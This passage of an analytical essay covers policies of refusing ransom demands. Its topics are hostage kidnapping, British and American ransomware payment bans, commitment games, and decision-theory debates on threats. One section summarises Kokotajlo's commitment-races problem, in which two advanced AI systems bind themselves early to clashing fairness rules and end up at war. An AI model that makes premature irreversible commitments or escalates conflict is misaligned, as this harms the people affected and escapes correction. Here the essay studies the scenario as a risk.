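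This is especially likely when kidnappers don't choose their victims by nationality. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins summarises, found that nationality affected what happened to hostages but apparently not who was taken. Many kidnappers seized whoever they came across, and some criminal gangs sold their captives to terrorists. In the $1,000 game, a policy of refusing gains nothing if threateners can't tell refusers from payers. Similarly, a government that refuses to pay such kidnappers makes its own hostages worse off without reducing the number of its citizens taken, even if its refusals make kidnapping slightly less profitable overall.

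Some groups may not have had a ransom in mind at the start. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an opinion piece in favour of paying, points out that the militant group ISIS held 17 hostages in Syria for months before it demanded any money. It also argues that most terrorist kidnappers begin with political demands and ask for money later. On the other side, the Council on Foreign Relations reports signs that Islamist groups in the Sahel and northern Nigeria are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls the evidence largely anecdotal. Jenkins suggests that the pattern in North Africa arose instead because European victims were easier to find in former French colonies.

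Secret payments make the effect of paying ransoms harder to measure. The Harvard Crimson (2014) cites a New York Times investigation that found France had paid almost $60 million to al-Qaeda and its affiliates since 2008. European governments publicly deny paying ransoms. If researchers record a secret ransom as a refusal, any kidnappings it encourages seem to follow a refusal, and the effect of paying looks smaller than it is. Private payments cause a similar problem, since an American company may have paid for a hostage whose government kept its promise not to pay.

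Nobody can count the kidnappings that a policy prevented, so the 87 per cent increase that the United States and Britain supposedly avoided is the difference between the actual number and the number the model predicts if they had conceded. Jenkins calls the findings robust but wants other possible explanations examined more closely, while New America sees no evidence that refusing concessions makes Americans and Britons safer than other Westerners. The dispute is partly about how far to trust a statistical model over a comparison of actual totals, since both leave out something important.

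### What happens to the hostages

There is much less doubt that hostages from countries that refuse to pay do worse. According to New America, captors murdered 90 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of the Britons and 25 per cent of the Americans. Loertscher and Milton similarly found that jihadists killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages.

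Hatred of the United States probably explains some of this difference. Comparing hostages held by the same group in the same place rules out some other explanations, such as local conditions and the captors' general brutality. ISIS murdered three of the four Americans it held in Syria, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held there. Even this comparison can't separate the effect of ransom policy from that of nationality, because the American government was also bombing ISIS.

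After a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau in 2010, French President Nicolas Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, though France still paid ISIS in 2014. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after the attempt to rescue Germaneau. New America blames the tougher policy, but Germaneau's captors murdered him after the raid, and four other hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for actual or threatened raids, so refusing to pay can't explain all the deaths.

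Rescue is the main alternative to payment, and it is dangerous. One in five attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists ended in a hostage's death. The South African hostage Pierre Korkie and the American hostage Luke Somers both died during an American raid in Yemen in 2014. A $200,000 ransom had already secured Korkie's release, which was due within hours. Countries that pay may also have fewer alternatives. Christopher Mellon, the New America report's lead author, told PBS that Germany, France, Italy and Spain lack the military capacity for such rescues.

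A citizen planning a trip abroad might still prefer a government that refuses to pay, if refusing made kidnappings rare enough to offset the worse outcomes for hostages. In New America's figures, jihadists did not free 75 per cent of their American hostages and 19 per cent of those from the European Union. If ransom policy explained the whole gap, refusing would make travellers safer only if it prevented more than about three quarters of kidnappings. The largest estimate from Brandt and colleagues is that concessions increase kidnappings by 87 per cent, which implies that refusing prevents only about 47 per cent of them (1 − 1/1.87).

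But policy probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose that paying would have lowered the American figure only from 75 to 45 per cent. For every 100 Americans taken and 75 not freed under a policy of refusing, there would be 187 taken and 84 not freed under a policy of paying, so refusing would be slightly safer. The evidence is too weak to show which calculation is closer to the truth.

Both calculations leave out the people whom terrorists harm with the money. Jenkins suggests picturing a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. New America accepts that ransoms have given terrorist groups large sums, but says they were a minor source of income for ISIS and that governments can cut off its funds in ways that don't lead to hostages' deaths.

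### Families who made no promise

A hostage's family usually had no say in a no-concessions policy, but under it they must bear a loss to deter kidnappers from taking strangers in future. They can accept that the policy is good for the country and still have strong reason to pay.

The American promise not to pay has never bound companies or private citizens. In its 2006 manual, the State Department urges them not to pay but doesn't forbid it, and Jenkins notes that American families regularly pay ransoms at home with help from the FBI. He has himself worked on cases abroad that ended in payment, and sees no contradiction with his view that the government shouldn't pay. Asharq Al-Awsat points out that when Washington refuses to negotiate, relatives almost have to negotiate themselves if they want the hostage back.

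Officials nevertheless warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they might be prosecuted for giving material support to terrorists if they tried to arrange a ransom. In June 2015, President Obama announced that the government would not prosecute families for paying. He also created offices to coordinate hostage recovery and work with relatives, but the government itself would still make no concessions.

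Letting families pay is humane, but it weakens the policy as a deterrent. Kidnappers who want money care about the chance that somebody will pay, and a government's promise not to pay removes only one possible payer. In 118 of the 356 American cases that Jenkins examined, the database does not identify the kidnappers. He thinks most of them were criminal gangs, which would take money from a family as readily as from a government.

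### Making the promise binding

Sandler and Arce argue that a government needs some restraint on its later choices, such as a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding. A punishment that the government can waive in an emergency doesn't solve the problem, because an emergency is when it will want to concede.

Delegating negotiations has often made promises not to pay less credible. Schelling's house buyer sends an agent who has no authority to raise the offer, but governments have left hostage negotiations to others who were free to concede. In 1985, hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. The United States promised only that it would not retaliate against Lebanon. Israel released some prisoners during the negotiations, denying any connection, and 700 more after the last hostages were free. In 2014,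 Qatar negotiated the release of the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis from an al-Qaeda affiliate. Everyone involved denied that a ransom was paid, but many people suspected a deal. Such arrangements save lives and leave the official policy intact, but they give future kidnappers hope of winning concessions.

A ban on private payments is meant to close this gap. Under a 1991 law, Italian magistrates froze the assets of a kidnapped person's family so that relatives could not raise a ransom. This is a stronger commitment than a fine because it tries to make payment impossible, not just expensive. It works only if the family has no other source of money and the authorities know about the kidnapping. Relatives who expect to lose access to their savings have a good reason not to call the police. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time with little apparent effect,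 and warns that a ban may simply make negotiations secret. That could even help kidnappers, since the police are less likely to catch them if nobody reports the crime.

A ban enforced by prosecution also has a time-inconsistency problem. The state threatens to punish families to stop them from paying. But once parents have paid and their child is home, putting them on trial can't undo the payment, and many people would find it repugnant. Families and kidnappers can both foresee that prosecutors will hesitate. Britain also forbids insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists, and a threat to punish an insurance company is more credible than a threat to punish a hostage's parents.

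## Ransomware and laws that forbid payment

A government can fine a council or a power company for paying a ransom more easily than it can punish a hostage's parents. Britain and several American states have passed or proposed bans on paying ransomware gangs. These gangs encrypt a victim's files, or copy them and threaten to publish them, and demand money, usually in cryptocurrency. A gang that has encrypted the files can carry out its threat just by withholding the decryption key, so a victim who refuses to pay can expect to stay locked out of them.

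Attacks are also easy to repeat. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) explains that organised groups supply the software to other criminals for a share of the ransom, so an attacker needs little technical skill. Many attackers target anyone whose systems they can get into. They are attracted by the chance that victims in general will pay. One victim's refusal lowers that chance only slightly, and the effect is spread across all potential victims.

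### One company and a hundred

In an invented example, 100 similar companies each have a 1 per cent chance of an attack every year, plus 0.2 percentage points for each of the 100 that would pay. An attack costs a company $600,000 if it pays, including the ransom, and $1,000,000 if it refuses.

| What the companies would do | Company considered | Its yearly chance of an attack | Its expected yearly loss |
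|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 would pay | Any of them | 21% | $126,000 |
| 99 would pay, one would refuse | The one that would refuse | 20.8% | $208,000 |
| One would pay, 99 would refuse | The one that would pay | 1.2% | $7,200 |
| All 100 would refuse | Any of them | 1% | $10,000 |

Each company is better off being willing to pay, whatever the others do. But they all lose far less if none of them is willing to pay than if all of them are. If one company starts refusing while the rest still pay, its expected loss rises by $82,000 a year, and the other 99 together save $118,800.

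In the $1,000 game, the target wanted to commit itself to refusing before any threat came. A single company here does not, because refusing lowers its own chance of an attack only from 21 to 20.8 per cent. The time inconsistency arises at the level of the group. Before any attack, all 100 companies would vote for a rule that made everyone refuse. After an attack, the victim saves $400,000 by paying, whatever it promised the others. A voluntary pledge is therefore weak, because companies do better by not joining, and those that do join do better by breaking it once attacked.

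A law can solve both problems if it covers all the companies and the penalty for paying is above $400,000. It works as a commitment that someone else imposes on the victim. A company could vote for such a law and still plan to pay if the law failed to pass, without contradicting itself.

Victims may save less by paying than this example assumes. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which an attack cost an average of $5.06 million for businesses that paid the ransom and $5.17 million for those that refused. The $5.06 million excludes the ransom itself, so on these averages a business that paid a ransom of more than $110,000 would have done better to refuse. But businesses with poor backups are probably more likely to pay and would have had higher costs anyway, so the averages may understate what paying saved them.

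### Backups and the size of the demand

Some economic models of ransomware treat it as a kind of kidnapping. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) describes earlier work that used Selten's model to find the attacker's best demand and Lapan and Sandler's to decide whether victims should try to deter attacks. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020) analyses the attack as a Bayesian game, in which the hacker and the victim each lack some information and rely on probabilities. It derives conditions under which an organisation should pay, and studies how the cost and the chance of recovering the files affect both sides.

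A simpler example shows how the victim's backups influence the demand. Suppose that recovering without the attacker's key costs v, and that a key bought for r works with probability k. A victim who pays still has to recover the files the hard way if the key fails, so paying is better when

r + (1 − k)v < v, or equivalently r < kv.

If recovery without the key would cost $1.25 million and the key has an 80 per cent chance of working, the victim will pay up to $1 million. Better backups reduce the recovery cost, and therefore the most the victim will pay.

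Now suppose an attacker hits ten victims and can't tell how good their backups are. Three have full backups and would each pay up to $50,000, four have partial backups and would each pay up to $300,000, and three have none and would each pay up to $1 million. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if two of the three victims without backups had made partial ones.

| Demand | Victims who pay | Attacker's income | Victims who pay if two more have partial backups | Attacker's income |
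|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10 | $500,000 | 10 | $500,000 |
| $300,000 | 7 | $2,100,000 | 7 | $2,100,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 3 | $3,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

At first the attacker earns most by demanding $1 million, although seven victims in ten refuse. After the improvement in backups, it earns most by demanding $300,000. Its income falls by 30 per cent, but the share of victims who pay rises from 30 to 70 per cent. The one remaining victim without backups saves $700,000 because of the lower demand. One organisation's backups can therefore help others, just as its refusal to pay can.

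An organisation has no reason to count that benefit to others when it decides whether to make backups. Fang and colleagues find that whether backups are worthwhile for the victim depends on their cost. For example, with a 5 per cent yearly chance of an attack, backups that reduce the loss from $1 million to $300,000 save an average of $35,000 a year. A company that cares only about its own losses won't spend $40,000 a year on them.

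A ban makes attacks less profitable by reducing how many victims pay. In the original example, the attacker earns an average of $300,000 per attack. Suppose each attack costs the attacker $20,000. If the ban covers every victim and they all obey it, the attacker loses money. But if the ban covers only some victims and the attacker can't tell which, attacking stays profitable until the ban covers more than 93 per cent of them. Until then, the covered victims face as many attacks as before and can no longer pay.

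### How many victims pay

Ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025, the second yearly fall in a row, and fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. These figures come from Chainalysis, as reported in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it benefits when governments and companies see ransomware as a serious problem that tracing can help solve. Its totals probably also miss payments to accounts nobody has linked to a gang.

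The Home Office's assessment for Britain uses payment rates of 11, 22 and 33 per cent. The 11 per cent figure comes from Trend Micro, which sells security software. The 33 per cent figure is a National Crime Agency estimate of how many victims engaged with the criminals, some of whom may not have paid. The 22 per cent figure is the midpoint between the two.

The worldwide decline came before any British ban, so a further fall after one would not prove that the ban had worked. The payment rate is an especially poor measure of a ban's success, because gangs that demand less may persuade more victims to pay yet earn less overall.

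### The British plan

In January 2025 the British government began a public consultation on banning payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and transport. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of respondents supported the ban and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. The survey had only 233 respondents, who had chosen to take part.

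The UK government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would go ahead with a ban on ransomware payments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will cover hospitals, schools, councils and the rest of the public sector, along with infrastructure providers such as power stations and transport hubs. Government departments already have a policy of not paying. Ministers intend to put the ban into the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable or method of enforcement.

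Organisations that break the ban could face fines or other sanctions, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. Help Net Security, citing the BBC, reports that the ban will also apply when a gang steals data without encrypting anything. Other businesses may still pay, because the government considers a ban on all private companies disproportionate. In its 2025 assessment, the Home Office had found little industry support for a complete ban and warned that some small firms can recover only by paying.

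The government has also weakened the part of its original proposal that would have required victims outside the ban to tell officials before paying. That notice would have let the government block payments that broke sanctions laws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that these victims will now have to disclose payments only afterwards. Medium and large organisations must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a further report after 28 days.

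### The American state laws

North Carolina enacted its ban in November 2021 as part of a budget law. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* forbids state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with the attacker. They must consult the state's Department of Information Technology instead. The law covers cities, counties, public schools and the state university, but not private companies.

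North Carolina's ban on communication resembles Schelling's advice to send an agent who has no authority to raise the offer, except that it allows no agent at all. Its wording applies to attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it, so it doesn't appear to cover gangs that only steal files. The section itself contains no exception for emergencies and sets no penalty.

Florida followed in 2022 with a law that forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand. A much broader New York bill, quoted in Route Fifty's *NC prohibits agencies from paying ransoms* (2022), would have barred any entity in the state from paying a ransom or having someone else pay on its behalf, which appears to rule out payment by an insurer.

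North Carolina's legislators hoped that attackers would lose interest in public bodies that could not even negotiate, according to Mondaq's *To pay the ransom or not to pay the ransom*. Lawmakers there and in Pennsylvania also suggested that attackers would look for victims in other states. If they did, a state that counted only the attacks within its borders could consider its law a success even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

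### Whether a ban deters attacks

Supporters of a ban argue that most gangs want money and will give up on targets that can't pay. The Home Office, one of those supporters, thinks attacks will probably continue until criminals learn that organisations the ban covers won't pay, and that recovery will cost those organisations more in the meantime.

The Home Office has not put a monetary value on the attacks that a ban might prevent, or on the extra harm from those that still happen. Its central estimate is that a targeted ban would cost £2.1 million over ten years, almost all of it in running costs for the government. It also calculates that a package of measures would pay for itself if it made a severe attack on the electricity grid 5 per cent less likely. This shows how damaging such an attack would be, but it is not evidence that a ban would make one less likely.

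Measuring a ban's effect afterwards will be difficult too. The number of ransomware incidents reported to Britain's data protection regulator rose from 132 in the last quarter of 2022 to 511 in the second quarter of 2023, then fell to 211 in the third. These changes happened without a ban, and changes that large could easily hide the effect of one. The Home Office admits that it may be unable to measure any fall in payments, because so many victims don't report them.

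Deterrence also requires attackers to know whom the ban covers. The government will tell organisations if it classes them as critical infrastructure, but for security reasons it won't publish a full list. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who couldn't tell whether a victim was allowed to pay, a government spokesperson did not respond. The problem is more serious for private infrastructure companies than for hospitals and councils, which are easy to recognise.

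Some participants at a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted that attackers would check whether a victim was allowed to pay. They argued that most gangs are opportunistic and don't single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. The targeted ban would also cover only about 1.5 per cent of British organisations, based on the Home Office's rough count of 12,485 public bodies and 26,668 infrastructure operators, though these include many of the most important ones.

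Critics also expect gangs to move on to organisations that are still allowed to pay. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware* predicts more attacks on private companies, suppliers and smaller firms with weaker defences. The Home Office considers this a low risk because attackers are opportunistic. But if attackers are too opportunistic to seek out private companies, they are also unlikely to avoid hospitals. If the ban does deter attacks on public services, it will probably shift some of them to other organisations. The government could reasonably accept that, since an attack on a power station can do much more harm than one on an ordinary business.

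Like kidnappers who want publicity, ransomware gangs can gain even when a victim refuses to pay. They can sell the files they have copied or use them for fraud, and a ban on ransom payments doesn't remove that income.

### Hidden payments

An organisation covered by a ban may still pay in secret if it is desperate to recover. Some respondents to the British consultation warned that penalties would push victims to hide payments and discourage them from reporting attacks. The police would then know less about the gangs, which would still be receiving money.

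The Home Office answers that most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to process an illegal payment, which should make it hard for a public body to pay. But in the example with ten victims, an attack costs only $20,000, so attackers break even if one victim in fifty pays $1 million. Three in ten pay without a ban, so a ban would have to stop more than 14 out of every 15 payments to make attacks unprofitable.

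The size of the penalty is also hard to set. If the fine is too small, paying the ransom is still cheaper than refusing, but a large fine adds to the losses of an organisation that criminals have already harmed. Respondents to the consultation preferred civil penalties to criminal ones, by 44 to 31 per cent. Officials may also be reluctant to fine a hospital that has already paid, just as prosecutors may hesitate to charge a hostage's family.

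### Hospitals and emergency exemptions

The strongest objection to a ban is that some victims can't wait. In 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which provides pathology services to London hospitals. By late September, two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures because of the disruption. A decryption key from the attackers might not have restored the service quickly, but a hospital that believes paying could save lives has a strong reason to do it.

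In the British consultation, 43 per cent of respondents favoured exceptions and 40 per cent opposed them. Supporters mainly wanted them for threats to life, national security or essential services. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said there would be "national security exemptions", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions* reported. The Cabinet Office's announcement a year later mentions none. A bill that the Pennsylvania Senate approved in January 2022 has a more precise exception. According to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*, it would forbid using public money for ransoms unless the governor declared a disaster emergency and authorised the payment.

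An exemption of this kind brings back the time inconsistency that the ban was meant to remove. The governor would decide after the attack and, if the harm was large enough, approve the payment for the same reason the hospital wanted to make it. Attackers can foresee this, so they still have a reason to attack hospitals.

The victims most likely to qualify for an exemption are also the ones who would pay the most. In the example, all the attacker's income comes from the three victims in ten with the most to lose. Suppose everyone obeys the ban, but the government allows one victim in ten to pay $1 million because lives are at risk. The attacker then earns an average of $100,000 per attack, five times what an attack costs. It can earn more by concentrating on organisations likely to get permission, or by doing enough damage to create an emergency. Gauthier's objection to exceptions on Parfit's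 island also applies here.

Requiring approval from a senior minister would make exemptions rarer, but it would deter attackers only if they expected the minister to refuse in most emergencies. Keeping the criteria for approval secret might help a little, until a few payments became public.

The argument against exemptions is much weaker if the ban doesn't deter attacks. If gangs attack hospitals without checking whether the hospitals can pay, forbidding payment in an emergency protects hardly anyone and may lead to deaths. An exemption does the most damage when the ban would otherwise have removed nearly all of the attackers' income. Whether to oppose exemptions or insist on them should therefore depend on how confident one is that the ban will deter attacks.

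Better backups and faster recovery reduce the conflict, because organisations that have them lose less by refusing to pay, even after an attack. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity consultant who doubts that a payment ban would stop the gangs, told the BBC that it could still encourage organisations to prepare better. The British government has promised £90 million for defence and recovery alongside the ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will remain free to pay.

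## Two parties who can both commit

A ban on ransom payments deters attacks only if gangs adjust to it. A gang could instead commit to attacking hospitals and destroying their files whatever the law says, hoping the government will give in. Parfit's threat-fulfiller has the same advantage over anyone who can still change their mind. When both sides can commit, each wants to do it first, and both lose if they commit to incompatible policies.

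### Who binds first

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, illustrate this with a small game. Row chooses the top or bottom row, and Col chooses the left or right column. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Col's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever Col does, Row gets 1 more from Top than from Bottom. Col therefore expects Top and chooses Left, which gives Row only 1. But if Row can convince Col that she has committed to Bottom, he does better by choosing Right, which gives her 2. Col would like to commit to Left first, because Row then does best with Top, which gives her 1 and him 3. If both commit and neither finds out in time about the other's commitment, both get nothing.

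The $1,000 game works similarly when both parties can commit. In the version below, carrying out the threat costs the threatener $1,000,000, as in Mechanical Blackmail. Each party either binds itself at once or waits to see what the other does. Each cell gives the target's result and then the threatener's.

| | Threatener waits | Threatener binds itself to punish refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Target waits | No credible threat: $0, $0 | Target pays: −$1,000, +$1,000 |
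| Target binds itself to refuse | No threat: $0, $0 | Harm follows: −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

A commitment helps only if the other side learns of it in time. Let v be the probability that the threatener sees the target's commitment before making its own. A target who commits to not paying expects to lose (1 − v) × $1,000,000, while a target who waits pays $1,000 if the threatener commits. Committing is therefore better than waiting for a committed threatener only if v is above 99.9 per cent. The threatener needs to be about as confident that the target will see its commitment, because it gains $1,000 if the target sees it in time and could lose $1,000,000 if not.

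Larger demands make early commitment more tempting. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher demands $100 million and the virus would cost each side $150 million. The target should commit early if the chance that the researcher sees its commitment in time is above one third. The researcher should commit early if the chance that the target sees its commitment in time is above 60 per cent. But both calculations assume that the other side checks for a commitment before making its own. If both sides rely on this and commit without checking, each loses $150 million.

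Threats are usually conditional, which allows another kind of clash. In the game above, Row could commit to Top if Col plays Left and to Bottom otherwise, while Col commits to Right if Row plays Top and to Left otherwise. No outcome satisfies both commitments. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid this by assuming the players commit in a fixed order. They find that committing earlier is not always better, but leave open what determines the order.

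### Programs that read each other

Computer programs seem to avoid the question of who commits first, because each party can read the other's program before acting. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong (2010) presents a model of blackmail that he credits to Yudkowsky. A Baron has had an affair with a Countess and could reveal it, which would leave each of them 100 worse off. She could pay him 10 to keep quiet. The Baron has four tactics, each fixing what he will do if she pays and what he will do if she doesn't.

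| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Baron's result, Countess's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a word | Silent | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

Both parties leave the decision to programs:

1. The Baron's program reads the Countess's program and checks that it would treat his tactic as a fixed fact.
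2. It runs her program against each of his four tactics and records the results.
3. It adopts the tactic that gives him the most, which is blackmail.
4. Her program works out his tactic, by running his program if necessary, and picks the better reply, which is to pay.

The Baron would make the same choice even if revealing the affair cost him a million instead of 100, because he expects never to have to do it.

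His success depends on which program treats the other's choice as fixed. Suppose instead that the Countess's program tests her policies against his program. He blackmails her if her policy is to pay, but his best reply to a policy of never paying is not to blackmail her. Her program therefore adopts that policy, and she loses nothing.

If each program tests the other by running it, the Baron's program runs the Countess's, which runs the Baron's again, and neither finishes. Armstrong points out that they can't both be right to assume that the other treats their choice as fixed. A time limit would stop the loop, but each program would then need a fallback for when time runs out. If the fallbacks are "blackmail" and "never pay", the programmers have made the same incompatible commitments as before, and both parties lose 100.

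Programs can avoid the loop by comparing their texts instead of running each other. Harrenstein and colleagues mention Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, which works this way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program can cooperate if the other program has the same text and defect otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. Comparing texts is easy, whereas no general method can tell whether two different programs will always behave alike. But a single extra space makes the texts differ, so the method is of little use to parties who write their programs separately.

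### Commitment races

In a discussion of Armstrong's essay, one reader claimed that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that a program is committed from the start, so there is no "first". Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, suggests that the order depends on what each party has learned about the other when it chooses, rather than on clock time.

Kokotajlo considers agents who judge acts only by their expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. He calls them bullies and cowards, because they make threats likely to work and give in to credible threats from others. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of anyone else's commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this at once, they crash.

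The race also rewards agents for committing before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows. When they meet years later, they go to war.

These two standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree, and B has no use for more than 6. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so A gets 6.25 and B gets 3.75. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they demand 11.25 units in total, and each thinks the other is demanding an unfair share.

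Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the advantage of moving early pushes them to commit before they know enough to choose well. He also considers the objection that people rarely get into such costly fights. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI system might only have to alter its code, and a bad reputation may restrain it less. He doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

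*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist others' influence by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to a weaker claim. The author now claimed that if both sides have raced and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution might still prevent the overlap from causing a disaster.

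### Whether updateless choice helps

An updateless target sets its policy as if no threat had been made yet, so learning of a threatener's commitment doesn't make it pay. A threatener who can read the target's program sees this and has no reason to make the threat. Samin (2024) argues in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that an agent's choice need not depend on when it learns of the other side's commitment.

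But the threatener can be updateless too. It may decide that its best policy is to punish every refusal, whatever the target's policy, because targets who know this will pay. A commenter on Samin's essay points out that both sides have the same incentive to adopt a policy that ignores the other's policy. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent still has to decide how much to learn before it becomes updateless.

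The result depends on what each side believed at the start. Suppose the target believes that almost all threateners leave refusers alone, and the threatener believes that almost all targets pay someone who can't back down. If each follows the policy that looks best given its beliefs, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, makes this objection to Samin in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). It would be foolish to threaten a target known to refuse, but the threatener may have committed itself when it expected the target to pay.

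The two positions aren't quite the same, though, because a stubborn threatener loses something each time a target refuses. As in the chain-store model, threatening everyone is profitable only if few enough targets refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail the limit is about 0.1 per cent of targets, but it would be 99 per cent if carrying out a threat cost only $10. Updateless refusal is therefore most promising when threats are expensive to carry out. The comment on Samin's essay adds that targets might cooperate to resist threats, but that other factors might favour threateners.

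### What counts as a threat

An agent that refuses threats but accepts offers needs to tell them apart. "Pay me $1,000 or I'll burn down your shop" and "pay me $1,000 or I won't mend your roof" have the same form, but someone who refused both kinds of proposal could hardly buy anything. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, while a successful bargain doesn't encourage anyone to do harm.

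The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the target's position with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the speaker had stayed away. A threat leaves the target worse off than this baseline, while an offer doesn't. By the time the target has to decide, the baseline is no longer an option. The target also can't work it out from the results of paying and refusing, since paying $1,000 may be better than refusing whether the proposal is a threat or an offer.

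In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick defined the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean either what was likely to happen or what ought to happen. The two meanings can lead to opposite answers, as the following table shows. The first two cases are Nozick's.

| Proposal | Compared with what was likely | Compared with what ought to happen |
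|---|---|---|
| A slave owner who beats a slave daily will skip today's beating in return for an extra task | Offer | Threat |
| A dealer who usually sells drugs to an addict for money will now do so only if the addict also beats someone up | Threat | Offer |
| A passer-by will save a drowning child only for $1,000 | Offer | Threat |

Where the two baselines give different results, Nozick suggested using the one the recipient would prefer, which makes all three proposals threats. But people who disagree about what they owe each other will then also disagree about who is making a threat. When firefighters strike, the union and the city may each accuse the other of holding the public to ransom.

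If the baseline is whatever was likely to happen, threateners can also manipulate it. A gang that breaks a shop's windows every week for a year makes broken windows the normal course of events. If the gang then proposes to stop for $1,000 a month, that counts as an offer.

One way to prevent this is to ask what the other party would do if it thought the target would never respond to incentives. The gang would have no reason to break windows, so its proposal is a threat. A roofer still wouldn't mend the roof for free, so the roofer's proposal is an offer. But someone who enjoys breaking windows would break them anyway, so this test counts his proposal to stop as an offer. That would give people who want to make threats a reason to learn to enjoy breaking windows.

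Samin would decide whether to give in by looking at why the other party would do the harm. A lender repossesses a house to recover the money it is owed, for example, so the borrower should keep paying the mortgage. A reader of his essay says that if carrying out the "threat" leaves the speaker no worse off than never making it, it is really a promise. This is close to Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. Samin adds that the target should still refuse if someone made themselves want to do the harm so that others would give in.

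Another reader asks what a driver should do about a boulder rolling towards her. She should obviously swerve, but if everyone swerves for boulders, threateners have a reason to send boulders or disguise themselves as boulders. Samin replies that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that someone sent to influence it. This is consistent, but it requires the driver to know where the boulder came from, and she may have only seconds to find out.

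### Refusing some of the time

A target can adopt a policy between always paying and never paying. Samin proposes one called partial refusal, which he takes from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky and introduces with the Ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

Suppose the responder thinks a 5:5 split of $10 is fair. If she refuses everything worse, the proposer has a reason to be fair, but she gets nothing whenever he isn't. Samin's responder instead sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but just rarely enough that the proposer expects less from it than from a fair one. If he wants to keep $8, she accepts with a probability just under 5/8, so he gets just under $8 × 5/8 = $5 on average.

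| Proposer wants to keep | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average lost through refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The responder should go a little further below these limits as the offers get worse, so that a greedier proposer also does worse on average.

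With partial refusal, the parties lose less when they disagree about fairness. In the earlier example, A demands 6.25 units and B thinks A deserves 5. B can accept with a probability just under 5/6.25, or 80 per cent, so they end up with nothing about one time in five instead of every time.

A pure threat offers the target no gain to share, and the fair outcome is for the threatener to stay away. Let p be the probability that the target pays. The threatener gains d if the target pays and loses c if it refuses, so it expects to lose money when

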